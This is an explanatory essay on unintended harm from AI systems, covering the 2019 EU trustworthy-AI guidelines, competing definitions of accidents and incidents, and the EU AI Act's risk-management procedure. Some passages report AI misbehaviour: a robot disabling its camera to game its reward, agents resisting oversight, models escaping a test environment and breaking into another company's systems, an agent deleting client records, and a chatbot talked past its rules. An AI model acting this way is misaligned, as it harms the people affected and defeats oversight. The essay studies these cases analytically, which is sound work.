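# Unintended harm from AI systems and what would justify public confidence that they will not cause it

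## The European guidelines of 2019 and the terms of the question

Unintended harm from an AI system is harm that neither its maker nor its user meant to cause. For example, a hospital's software may rank a sick woman as low priority because its developers trained it on records with few patients like her, or a car's driver-assistance system may brake for a shadow, causing the car behind to run into it. In misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do harm with a system or to break its rules of use, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. Evidence about one problem tells us little about the other. For example, a voice generator that fraudsters cannot exploit may still garble a doctor's prescription.

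What would justify public confidence that an AI system will not cause unintended harm? In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, made an unusually strong demand for such confidence. The group wrote in the "Robust AI" paragraph of its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) that individuals and society must be confident that AI systems "will not cause any unintentional harm". EU legislators later wrote "unintended" with the same meaning.

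Taken at its word, this is a great deal to ask. Nobody asks it of aspirin.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and with what authority

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and to advise governments on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries, 44% of them women, with backgrounds ranging from philosophy and law to engineering, business and consumer advocacy. The group published a first draft on 18 December 2018 and opened it to comment for six weeks. More than 500 people and organisations responded. The final version came out on 8 April 2019, and the Commission welcomed it the same day.

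The Commission welcomed the guidelines but did not adopt them. The experts worked independently of the Commission, and the draft carried a notice that it should not be read as the Commission's official position. The guidelines were voluntary. Smuha writes that the group wanted to offer practical tools as well as a list of principles because voluntary ethics can turn into "an empty PR-exercise". Still, no regulator could fine a company for falling short of the sentence about confidence, and no court had to interpret it. That may be part of the reason the experts could phrase it so absolutely.

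In the final text, trustworthy AI has three components. It should be lawful, meaning that everyone involved complies with the applicable laws. It should be ethical, which the group spelled out in four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). And it should be robust, because a company can obey every law and mean well and still sell a machine that hurts people. According to the summary in the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, each component is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

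### From "technological mastery" to the social setting

Four months earlier, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had explained that case differently. It listed only two components of trustworthy AI: an "ethical purpose", which included compliance with the law, and technical robustness. It included robustness because, even with good intentions, "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". On this account, harm happens because engineers have not yet mastered their own technology, and the remedy is for them to master it better. The draft gave the example of a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings. Small changes to an image can lead such a network to mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Engineers have trouble explaining why, because the settings do not correspond to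 reasons that a person could read.

The phrase about mastery is gone from the April text. Systems now have to be both technically and socially robust, because AI can cause unintentional harm "even with good intentions". This change affects what evidence to ask for. For example, a program might read X-rays exactly as accurately as its maker promised, but radiologists who learn that it is usually right could start to look less carefully and miss tumours they would otherwise have caught. The code would have no bug, and even thorough laboratory tests would not reveal the problem, because it arises from how people work in a busy hospital. Engineers call the range of settings, inputs and uses to which a safety claim applies its operating conditions. Once the social setting counts as a source of harm, these conditions have to include the people around the system.

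The draft had already discussed social causes of harm, though later in the text. It described unintentional discrimination that arises from incomplete data, and poor governance that lets unauthorised people tamper with a system. It recommended diverse design teams and consultation with the people affected, alongside technical methods. It also warned that "traditional testing is not enough" for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and called for testing to continue after release. In April the group moved the social causes into the definition itself. It also cut the ten requirements to seven, in part by merging robustness and safety.

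Smuha reports that some commenters found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic, and that the experts were divided in much the same way. They disagreed most sharply over whether to mention hypothetical future systems with general intelligence at all. Because 52 people negotiated the text despite these disagreements, some of its sentences are likely to be in tension with others.

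### No harm, or as little as possible

The European guidelines of 2019 set two different standards for unintentional harm. The paragraph on robust AI calls for confidence that systems will not cause *any*. The section headed "Technical robustness and safety" calls for developers to build systems that behave reliably as intended while *minimising* unintentional and unexpected harm, and to prevent *unacceptable* harm. This second standard allows for some harm, since minimising harm means accepting that some will remain, and singling out unacceptable harm implies that some harm is acceptable.

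Official wording has varied between preventing unintended harm and minimising it. On its page about the guidelines, the European Commission combines the two standards, writing that robust systems are the only way to ensure that unintentional harm "can be minimized and prevented". Legislators used only the weaker standard when they summarised the requirement in the preamble to the EU AI Act of 2024. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, gives the aim as to "minimise unintended harm". Both standards were already in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft of the guidelines. The draft included a principle called "Do no Harm" and stated without qualification that AI systems "should not harm human beings", but it opened with the view that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole, and that Europe should maximise the benefits while minimising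 the risks.

The two standards are far apart. Suppose a system makes a harmful mistake once in every million decisions, with each decision independent of the others. Most people would call that a very good system. The chance that it makes *n* decisions without harming anyone is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% for a million decisions and about 1 in 22,000 for ten million, a number a popular service can reach in a day. The maker may have minimised harm as well as anybody could, yet the public can be almost certain that harm will occur. At that scale, only a failure rate of zero, or extremely close to it, would support the sentence about confidence as written.

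The safeguards the experts listed suggest that they did not expect unintended harm to be eliminated entirely. They wanted systems to classify and predict accurately, and to be reliable, which includes producing results that an independent evaluator can reproduce. They wanted auditability, so that someone can examine the algorithms, the data and the design process. They wanted a fallback plan, so that a system in trouble switches from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stops and waits for a human operator. They also wanted redress for people whom a system has harmed, partly because people trust more readily when they know redress exists. Accuracy and reliability make failures rarer, but a fallback plan and redress are useful only if some failures and harm still occur.

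The group was probably stating an ideal in one place and a working standard in another. But the working standard depends on the word "unacceptable", which the group did not quantify. A developer who had read the guidelines closely would know that some harm was tolerable, but not how much.

### Harm, hazard, risk and confidence

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing four terms from safety engineering. Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as the broken wrist of a neighbour who slips on your front step. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as ice on the step. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a house fire can be a greater risk than a paper cut even though it is much less likely. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, such as a driver's risk of dying in a crash despite wearing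 a seat belt.

The same distinctions apply to a network that confuses a school bus with an ostrich. The confusion becomes a hazard when the network moves from a research laboratory into a car. The risk depends on how often the car meets a bus under conditions that trigger the mistake, and on what the car then does. If the manufacturer adds a radar that detects large objects independently of the camera, the residual risk is the chance that the radar and the network fail together, weighted by how bad the collision would be.

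This definition of risk works only when somebody can estimate the probability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledged in its draft that for some very rare, very damaging events nobody can calculate the probability by scientific methods, and it gave self-improving general AI as one of the distant possibilities that still deserve attention. It advised spending money on reducing the uncertainty. For such events, "minimise the risk" is hard to turn into an instruction, since nobody can check whether the risk has gone down.

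Confidence in a claim is justified when it is as strong as the evidence supports. Suppose two people walk onto a frozen pond, one who has seen others do it and one who has drilled a hole and measured the ice. They may feel equally sure, and both may get across, but only the one who measured the ice has grounds for feeling sure. Justified confidence can also be low. If she drills and finds thin ice, she should doubt that it will hold her. People can therefore err by trusting a system without enough evidence or by refusing to trust one when the evidence supports it.

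The experts were not consistent about whether they sought trustworthiness or trust. In one passage of the draft they wrote that AI should be "demonstrably worthy of trust", which requires evidence. In others they recommended trustworthy AI because it would generate user trust and speed up adoption, and they described a design that would result in a system "perceived as trustworthy", a perception that good marketing can also create. SHERPA's *Supplemental document for EC consultation on white paper for AI* (2020) argues that trust is an inadequate basis for governance because engineers and ethicists mean different things by it, and that the primary aim should be to protect people from harm. This objection is sound but incomplete, because protecting people also requires someone to establish, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

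Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system meets a stated claim, such as a claim of safety. The expert group made a modest contribution to it. After a trial from June to December 2019, the group published a final checklist in July 2020, the month its mandate ended. eucrim's *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist* describes a self-assessment meant to help organisations see what risks a system might create and how to minimise them. A conscientious developer can learn a lot from such a list, but it is much weaker evidence for the public, because the people who fill it in have a product to sell and nobody else has to check their answers.

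### Rival grounds for confidence

There are several competing accounts of what would be better. EU legislators have settled on managed risk, in which a maker identifies the hazards, reduces them, and may sell the system once the remaining risk is acceptable. Others trust only measured failure rates, which means counting how often a system causes harm over enough use and comparing the figure with a human's or with a fixed limit. Advocates of the safety case want the developer to write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use and setting, and then to let critics challenge it. Some computer scientists insist on mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things, whatever input it receives. Supporters of independent audit care most about who does the checking, and would give little weight to evidence that outsiders have not examined. A more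 resigned view is that harm will happen, so confidence should rest on prompt reporting of incidents and guaranteed compensation for the people hurt.

Some people think that nothing on this list is enough yet for certain systems. The Dutch organisation ALLAI came close to that position in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), which commented on EU rules for general-purpose AI models. ALLAI wanted developers to start by answering what it called "Question 0", whether they should build and release the system at all, and to be obliged to stop if the answer was no.

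## How laws, standards and researchers define unintended harm

Each of these grounds for confidence depends on which harms people count. A carmaker that counts only crashes caused by faulty code will report fewer failures than one that also counts crashes that happened because drivers stopped watching the road after the code had usually worked. Researchers, lawmakers and standards bodies have written definitions that disagree on some basic points, including whether intent matters.

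### Accidents and the designer's intention

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who set much of AI safety's early technical agenda, wrote about "accidents". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines these as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It also describes them more broadly as cases where a human designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results".

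The two wordings, "unintended" and "unexpected", differ over harm that somebody foresaw. A dentist who drills a tooth expects the patient to be sore afterwards but does not want it, so the soreness is unintended but not unexpected. Similarly, a company may release a chatbot knowing that it will give a few users bad medical advice. That advice would not count as an accident if accidents had to be unexpected. "Unintended" is the better test for public confidence, because otherwise a company could lower its accident count by predicting the harm.

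Both wordings refer to the designer's intention, and designers leave most of what they intend unwritten. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional office robot whose designers reward it for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its way because its objective function (the formula that scores outcomes) doesn't account for vases. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but then they would need others for the electrical socket and the walls. They really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

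Turning those constraints into mathematics is hard. Suppose the designers penalise all change, so that the robot maximises

R − λ · d(sₜ, s₀)

where R is the reward for the task, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is its state now, d measures the distance between the two, and λ sets how much that distance costs. The robot now has a reason to stop other people from changing the room as well, since a colleague's coffee cup also increases d. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for a robot that is holding a heavy box, because letting go of it is hardly passive. The authors went through several refinements without settling on one. In practice, people call the broken vase an accident because any sensible person would have wanted it left alone, whatever the designers wrote down.

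"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The objective itself may be wrong. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. Sometimes the designers know what they want but cannot check the robot's work often enough, and it throws out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers. In other cases the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. A robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

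### Crashes with managers in them

Everything on that list is a technical problem for machine-learning engineers. Raji and Dobbe (2024) object in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that real deployments often fail for other reasons. They matched three of the listed problems with real cases.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and it attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time but had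 come to rely too heavily on the system, and the car's checks on the steering wheel did not keep the driver's attention on the road. Raji and Dobbe say the main cause in both cases was how people dealt with the safety feature, since the feature itself existed and could have worked.

Raji and Dobbe also object to the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their private data. The company stood to gain, while its subscribers lost privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes make such trades knowingly. They also point to harms from building AI systems, such as those to badly paid workers who label disturbing images. None of these harms departs from what the designer wanted, so a definition based on the designer's intention leaves them out.

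The evidence for this criticism is uneven. The pair chose their cases to fit the three problems, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are. One is hardly a case of harm. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson, which relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept it from using patient records. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had that disease, the system could not adapt. But doctors sensibly never trusted it with a real patient before the programme ended, so the result was wasted money.

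The best reply to the criticism is that Amodei and colleagues never presented accidents as a full account of what can go wrong. They named privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as separate problems that deserved support, and chose accidents because researchers could start experiments on them immediately. They could list research problems without deciding who is to blame for a crash. The technical failure also matters, because a car that had recognised the woman in time could have braked despite the managers' neglect.

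This defence of the paper works, but it does not help a lawmaker or a company that borrows the paper's definition for a safety claim. An engineer could solve every problem on the list and the company could still put an inattentive operator in the car. The paper also describes systems that only give people recommendations as typically having "relatively limited potential to cause harm", but recommendations have since become a standard example of how AI causes harm indirectly.

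### Definitions that leave intention out

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, took a different approach. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 legal and technical frameworks. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be any of the following:

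- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda define AI incidents without regard to intention. They state that "use" includes both intentional and unintentional misuse, so a fraudster's cloned voice and a garbled prescription can both be incidents. They grade events by what happened. A driverless lorry that runs a red light at an empty crossing is a near miss, which they class as an AI hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the lorry bruises a cyclist, the event is an incident, and if the cyclist dies, it is a serious incident. They reserve "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed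 its capacity to cope.

EU legislators wrote a very similar definition. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that results, even indirectly, in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD worked partly from a draft of the Act, so the resemblance is not evidence that the two groups reached the same view independently. Article 3 also adopts the engineers' definition of risk, which depends on harm, but "harm" is not among its 68 numbered definitions. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but did not change the definitions of risk and serious incident.

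International standards bodies had left intention out of their definitions long before. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides standards writers on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The US standards institute NIST says in its AI Risk Management Framework that a safe system should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Governments that adopted the OECD AI Principles agreed that systems should pose no "unreasonable" safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. UNESCO's member states came closest to the European guidelines of 2019 with their Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which equates safety risks with "unwanted harms" and calls for people to prevent and eliminate them. Unwanted harm includes harm that somebody foresaw,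 such as the sore jaw of the dentist's patient.

Regulators have good reasons to leave intention out of their definitions of harm. Intention is hard to prove, and any company that could escape a rule by claiming good intentions would do so. An injured person needs treatment whether or not the engineers intended the harm. Authorities also want reports of serious incidents early enough to spot a pattern, often before an investigator could establish what anyone intended.

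But such a definition counts crimes and malfunctions together. If the number of incidents doubles in a year, the cause could be worse software or more fraud, which require different remedies. A regulator can collect reports without asking about intention, but somebody has to sort them by cause before anyone can use them as evidence about unintended harm.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) offers a philosophical version of the same position, in which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from the development and deployment of AI. This covers bias and loss of privacy as well as terrorism and rogue machines. The two philosophers argue that definitions influence who gets funding and who attends policy meetings, so a narrow definition leaves harms to some people unaddressed. They treat the 2016 definition of accidents as close to their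 own, which seems generous given its reference to poor design. Their definition leaves some questions outside safety, such as whether a person is owed an explanation of a decision even if the explanation reduces no harm.

### Harm from systems that work as designed

The AI Act leaves intention out of its definition of a serious incident, but much of the Act still depends on a system's "intended purpose". Article 3 ties that purpose to what the maker has published, including "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a carmaker's advertisement shows a driver reading a newspaper, reading is part of the car's intended purpose, even if its engineers wrote otherwise in their emails. In effect, the law defines intention by what the maker published rather than by what the designer had in mind, and published material is much easier to check.

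The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Such misuse need not be malicious. A tired nurse who runs a child's scan through software meant for adults is misusing it in the Act's sense, though she may not know of any rule against it. More kinds of misuse become foreseeable as makers learn how people use their products. Once makers know that people fall asleep in cars with driver assistance, further cases are foreseeable.

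The European Union's 2026 amendments went further, prohibiting AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A maker breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is an unintended but "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the maker has not put adequate safeguards in place. Users break the law only if they use the system in order to make such material.

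It is less clear whether a system that does exactly what its maker promised can cause a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. On those descriptions, a hiring model that performs as intended and documented could never cause either. Yet the draft's examples of serious harm include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, with no suggestion that the system is malfunctioning. The examples are probably the better guide, because a rule that excused discrimination whenever the maker had documented it would be very hard to defend.

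### Indirect and collective harm

Many AI systems harm people only through somebody else's decision. The European Commission's draft guidance applies a familiar legal test, under which an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. So when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the injury. All four of the draft's examples of indirect harm involve a system that only scored, sorted or analysed something for a person. The Commission does not count an incident as the cause if the harm comes from a user's wrong and unexpected use of the system.

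The draft sets a higher threshold for harm to rights than for physical harm to people. A single death is a serious incident, but a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. A candidate rejected by a biased model may therefore have a good legal claim even if the rejection doesn't count as a serious incident. To qualify, property damage must leave the item unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5% of its purchase price.

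The OECD definition includes harm to a community itself, but the EU's list does not. Perset and Aranda also wrote "series of events" in the OECD definition so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. EU legislators deal with harm to society mainly as "systemic risk", a separate category that they limit to the most capable general-purpose models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different division in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with outside auditors examining four kinds of risk at leading AI companies: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena". The last category covers harms that arise between people and machines without malice or obvious error, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper leaves out slow structural changes, including the loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to AI.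 For example, radiologists might gradually get worse at reading scans because software reads most of them. If patients were harmed as a result, the OECD wording could probably cover it as a series of events. Under the Act, somebody would have to identify an incident, which is hard to date when the decline is gradual.

### Agents with the wrong goal

Harm caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by operating software or machines, is harder to call an accident. Developers train these systems by rewarding good results, but a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with good results during training. This is the system's goal only in the sense that its actions keep bringing about the same outcome, even when obstacles force it to take a different route. An agent can therefore be effective at bringing about an outcome its developer did not want, without having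 malfunctioned in the usual sense.

Brundage and colleagues define unintended system behaviour to include systems "behaving in ways that developers and users did not intend". They include agents with the wrong goal, even those "acting coherently in pursuit of goals", because no human intended what the agents did. They acknowledge that other researchers treat misalignment, the mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' wishes, as a separate category.

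Both choices are reasonable because they answer different questions. The agent belongs with the braking system that fails in fog if we are asking whether a person meant the harm, but not if we are asking how to prevent it. An engineer who adds an independent radar to a car can hope that fog and a radar fault will rarely coincide. An agent's failures, however, may cluster wherever the harmful step helps it towards its goal, and a more capable agent may take that step more effectively. Safeguards can also fail because an agent, unlike fog, resists human oversight, and Brundage and colleagues include such systems in their category.

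*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers presumably wanted to see hacking skill but did not want it used on another company's computers, so what the models did was only partly intended. The OECD definition clearly covers the event because it includes harm during development, before a system is sold.

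### Four cases

Four invented cases show how far apart the definitions are in practice.

In the first case, an automatic braking system fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, and she spends a week in hospital with a broken hip. In the second, an employer buys a model that predicts which applicants will stay for five years. It predicts accurately, and it ranks women lower because past records show that more of them left to care for children. In the third, a man who wants to lose weight quickly tells a chatbot that he is writing a novel, gets a starvation diet from it despite its rules, and collapses. In the fourth, an office agent assigned to produce a nightly report finds the disk full and deletes client records to make room.

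| Case | Accident (2016 paper) | AI incident (OECD) | Serious incident (AI Act) | Unintended system behaviour (2026 audit proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking system misses a pedestrian in fog | Yes, if fog was rare in the training data | Yes, and a serious one | Yes, if the maker promised braking in fog or could foresee that drivers would rely on it | Fits the wording, but the proposal covers only general-purpose AI |
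| Hiring model works as specified and disadvantages women | Arguable: the objective may be wrong, but the paper treats fairness as a separate problem | Yes, if the ranking breaches equality or labour law | Probably, if it breaches equality law on a large scale | Doubtful, and outside the scope unless a leading general-purpose model does the ranking |
| User talks a chatbot into dangerous advice | Arguable: the safeguards were weak, but the user set out to defeat them | Yes, whatever the user meant | Yes, if the injury is serious and the maker could foresee the trick | Probably, because the safeguards were inadequate |
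| Agent deletes records to finish its task | Yes, as a side effect that the objective ignored | Yes, as harm to property | Only if the loss is serious, for example if nobody can restore essential records | Yes: deleting critical files is one of the proposal's own examples |

An incident that meets the Act's definition does not always have to be reported, because the duty to report falls on makers of high-risk systems and many chatbots are not high-risk. Separate vehicle rules would govern most of the carmaker's duties.

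The hiring model causes the most disagreement, and whether its harm counts as unintended depends on what the employer knew and intended. If the employer did not know about the ranking, the harm is unintended. If an analyst pointed it out and the managers kept the model because it saved them money, they foresaw the harm without aiming at it, and whether it was still "unintended" depends on how strictly one reads the word. If they bought the model in order to hire fewer women, that is misuse. The model and its rankings are identical in all three cases, so no test of the software could distinguish them.

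The man with the diet shows that misuse and unintended harm can overlap. He broke the chatbot's rules on purpose, which makes this misuse, but neither he nor the company meant him to end up in hospital. Someone who used the same trick to get a recipe for poisoning a neighbour would have intended the harm. The two conversations might read much the same, so a company that looks only at its chat logs could easily put them in the same category.

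The severity of deleting the records may depend on whether someone other than the agent had backed them up. The European Commission counts the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore them. If a technician had made a backup the night before, the office could lose just a morning's work.

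## The case for managed risk under the EU AI Act

European product regulators accept that every useful product carries some risk, and they let its maker sell it once the remaining risk is acceptable. A backup, for example, reduces risk by limiting the harm from deleted records, though it doesn't prevent the deletion.

Most people rely on this arrangement when they take a lift. A lift can trap or drop its passengers, though stairs have risks too. Few passengers know the lift's accident rate or have seen the drawings of its brakes, but they can reasonably rely on it because the installer had to look for hazards, fit safeguards and satisfy an inspector. EU law treats toys and medical devices in much the same way, and the AI Act extends the approach to software.

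The best argument for this approach is that it can work before anyone is hurt. A new product has no accident record, but a maker who has to list hazards in advance may realize that a child could swallow a loose button. If she doesn't, investigators can later see from her records what she overlooked. A legal duty also makes it harder for careless companies to undercut careful ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the aim as ensuring that such systems "perform accurately and as intended", and that their risks are properly assessed and reduced. A maker could keep that promise, unlike a promise to cause no unintentional harm. The Commission's web page for the general public, *AI Act*, goes further and states that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", so critics could say that legislators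 have confused acceptable risk with trustworthiness.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, so this section describes how the procedure should work. In this example, a small software company sells supermarkets the hiring model that predicts which applicants will stay for five years.

### Classification

The company first has to work out whether its product is high-risk. The European Commission describes two high-risk categories. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which existing EU law requires an outside check. Legislators narrowed this category in 2026 to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. The second is a fixed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration,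 and justice and elections.

The hiring model falls under employment. The European Commission's draft guidelines include the example of a tool that ranks applicants. The Commission classes it as high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking, because the scores are still a main input to their decisions.

An AI system in one of the Act's high-risk categories can be exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems if it only does something minor, such as checking with a bar association that a lawyer's membership number is real. The maker decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons and register the system. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and predicting from a woman's employment history how long she will stay in a job is almost certainly profiling.

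### The risk management cycle

The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the next and central part of the procedure from the Act. The company has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when supermarkets use the model as intended. It then has to estimate how serious they are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. An obvious risk is that the model ranks women lower. A foreseeable misuse would be a busy manager rejecting everyone outside the top ten without opening their applications.

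Under the Act, the company should first remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, for example by predicting performance at work instead of length of stay. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should then add controls, such as a warning when a shortlist contains far fewer women than the pool of applicants. It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Finally, somebody has to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable, a term the Act does not define.

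The company must also test the model before selling it, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. Suppose it requires the model to shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men. In a test with 1,000 of each, the model shortlists 200 men and 150 women, a ratio of 75%, so it fails. After a redesign, it shortlists 190 men and 180 women, a ratio of about 95%, which meets the threshold.

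The redesigned model seems to pass, but the test is too small to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result, runs from about 79% to 114%. If the ratio stayed the same, the company would need around 13,000 applicants of each sex to put the whole interval above 90%. A careful company would therefore decide in advance both what ratio it wants and how certain it needs to be. The Act requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" but sets no numbers.

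Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If most supermarkets in a city bought the same model, a job applicant it ranked low could be rejected by all of them. That would seriously harm her, but the maker could do little about it by redesigning its software, so Article 9 may well not cover it.

### Data, documents, oversight and accuracy

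Other requirements address the usual causes of harm. The company must use suitable training and test data and check them for bias. Checking for bias can require sensitive information, since a company that doesn't know which applicants are disabled cannot easily tell whether its model ranks them unfairly. The Act lets makers of high-risk systems process such information if no alternative would work, provided they protect it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended a similar permission to organisations that use the systems, so a supermarket could run its own check.

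The company then writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. These documents are useful even if no official reads them before the sale. Under the amended Act, a public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain them through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. A rejected applicant could complain to such a body, which could then see what the company knew about its model's treatment of women.

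Human oversight means that people using the model can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. This is probably the weakest safeguard for a ranking tool, because a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon will read the ones at the top. The European Commission acknowledges the problem in its example of background-check software, where human review is formally part of the process but the software's output still heavily influences who advances.

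The model must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and secure against tampering. It should give an applicant the same score whether she sends her CV as a PDF or a Word file, and it should not move her to the top because she hid the words "outstanding candidate" in white text. Finally, the company needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities for doing all of this consistently, such as who can stop a release when a test fails.

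### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is how a maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For the hiring model, the company does this itself, and no outsider has to review anything beforehand. The company follows the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the Act's text. It verifies its quality management system, examines its documentation, and verifies that its development process matches what it wrote down. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

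Some other systems go to a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments divide the assessments as follows.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as ranking applicants, marking exams or scoring credit | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
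| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

When a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main procedure in 2026, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

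The comparison with lifts therefore overstates the outside scrutiny the hiring model receives. A notified body has to be involved before a new lift carries passengers or a surgeon implants a pacemaker. The rules treat the hiring model more like an ordinary toy, which its maker can usually assess alone if it follows the relevant standards. But toymakers have detailed standards on small parts and toxic paint, while the equivalent standards for hiring software are unfinished.

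### Monitoring after the sale

The maker's duties continue once supermarkets are using the model. It must collect data on how the model performs and use what it learns in its ongoing risk management. If one supermarket reports that its shortlists have become almost entirely male, the maker must reassess the risk. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways the maker planned and documented beforehand.

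Monitoring works better for some harms than others. A carmaker will usually hear about a crash, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The employer can count how many women a hiring model shortlists, but can learn almost nothing from the data about the model's most serious mistakes. The legislators also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

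### Harmonised standards and the delay

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these, reviews the results, and cites the ones it accepts in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A maker that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may choose not to follow the standard, but then it must show compliance another way.

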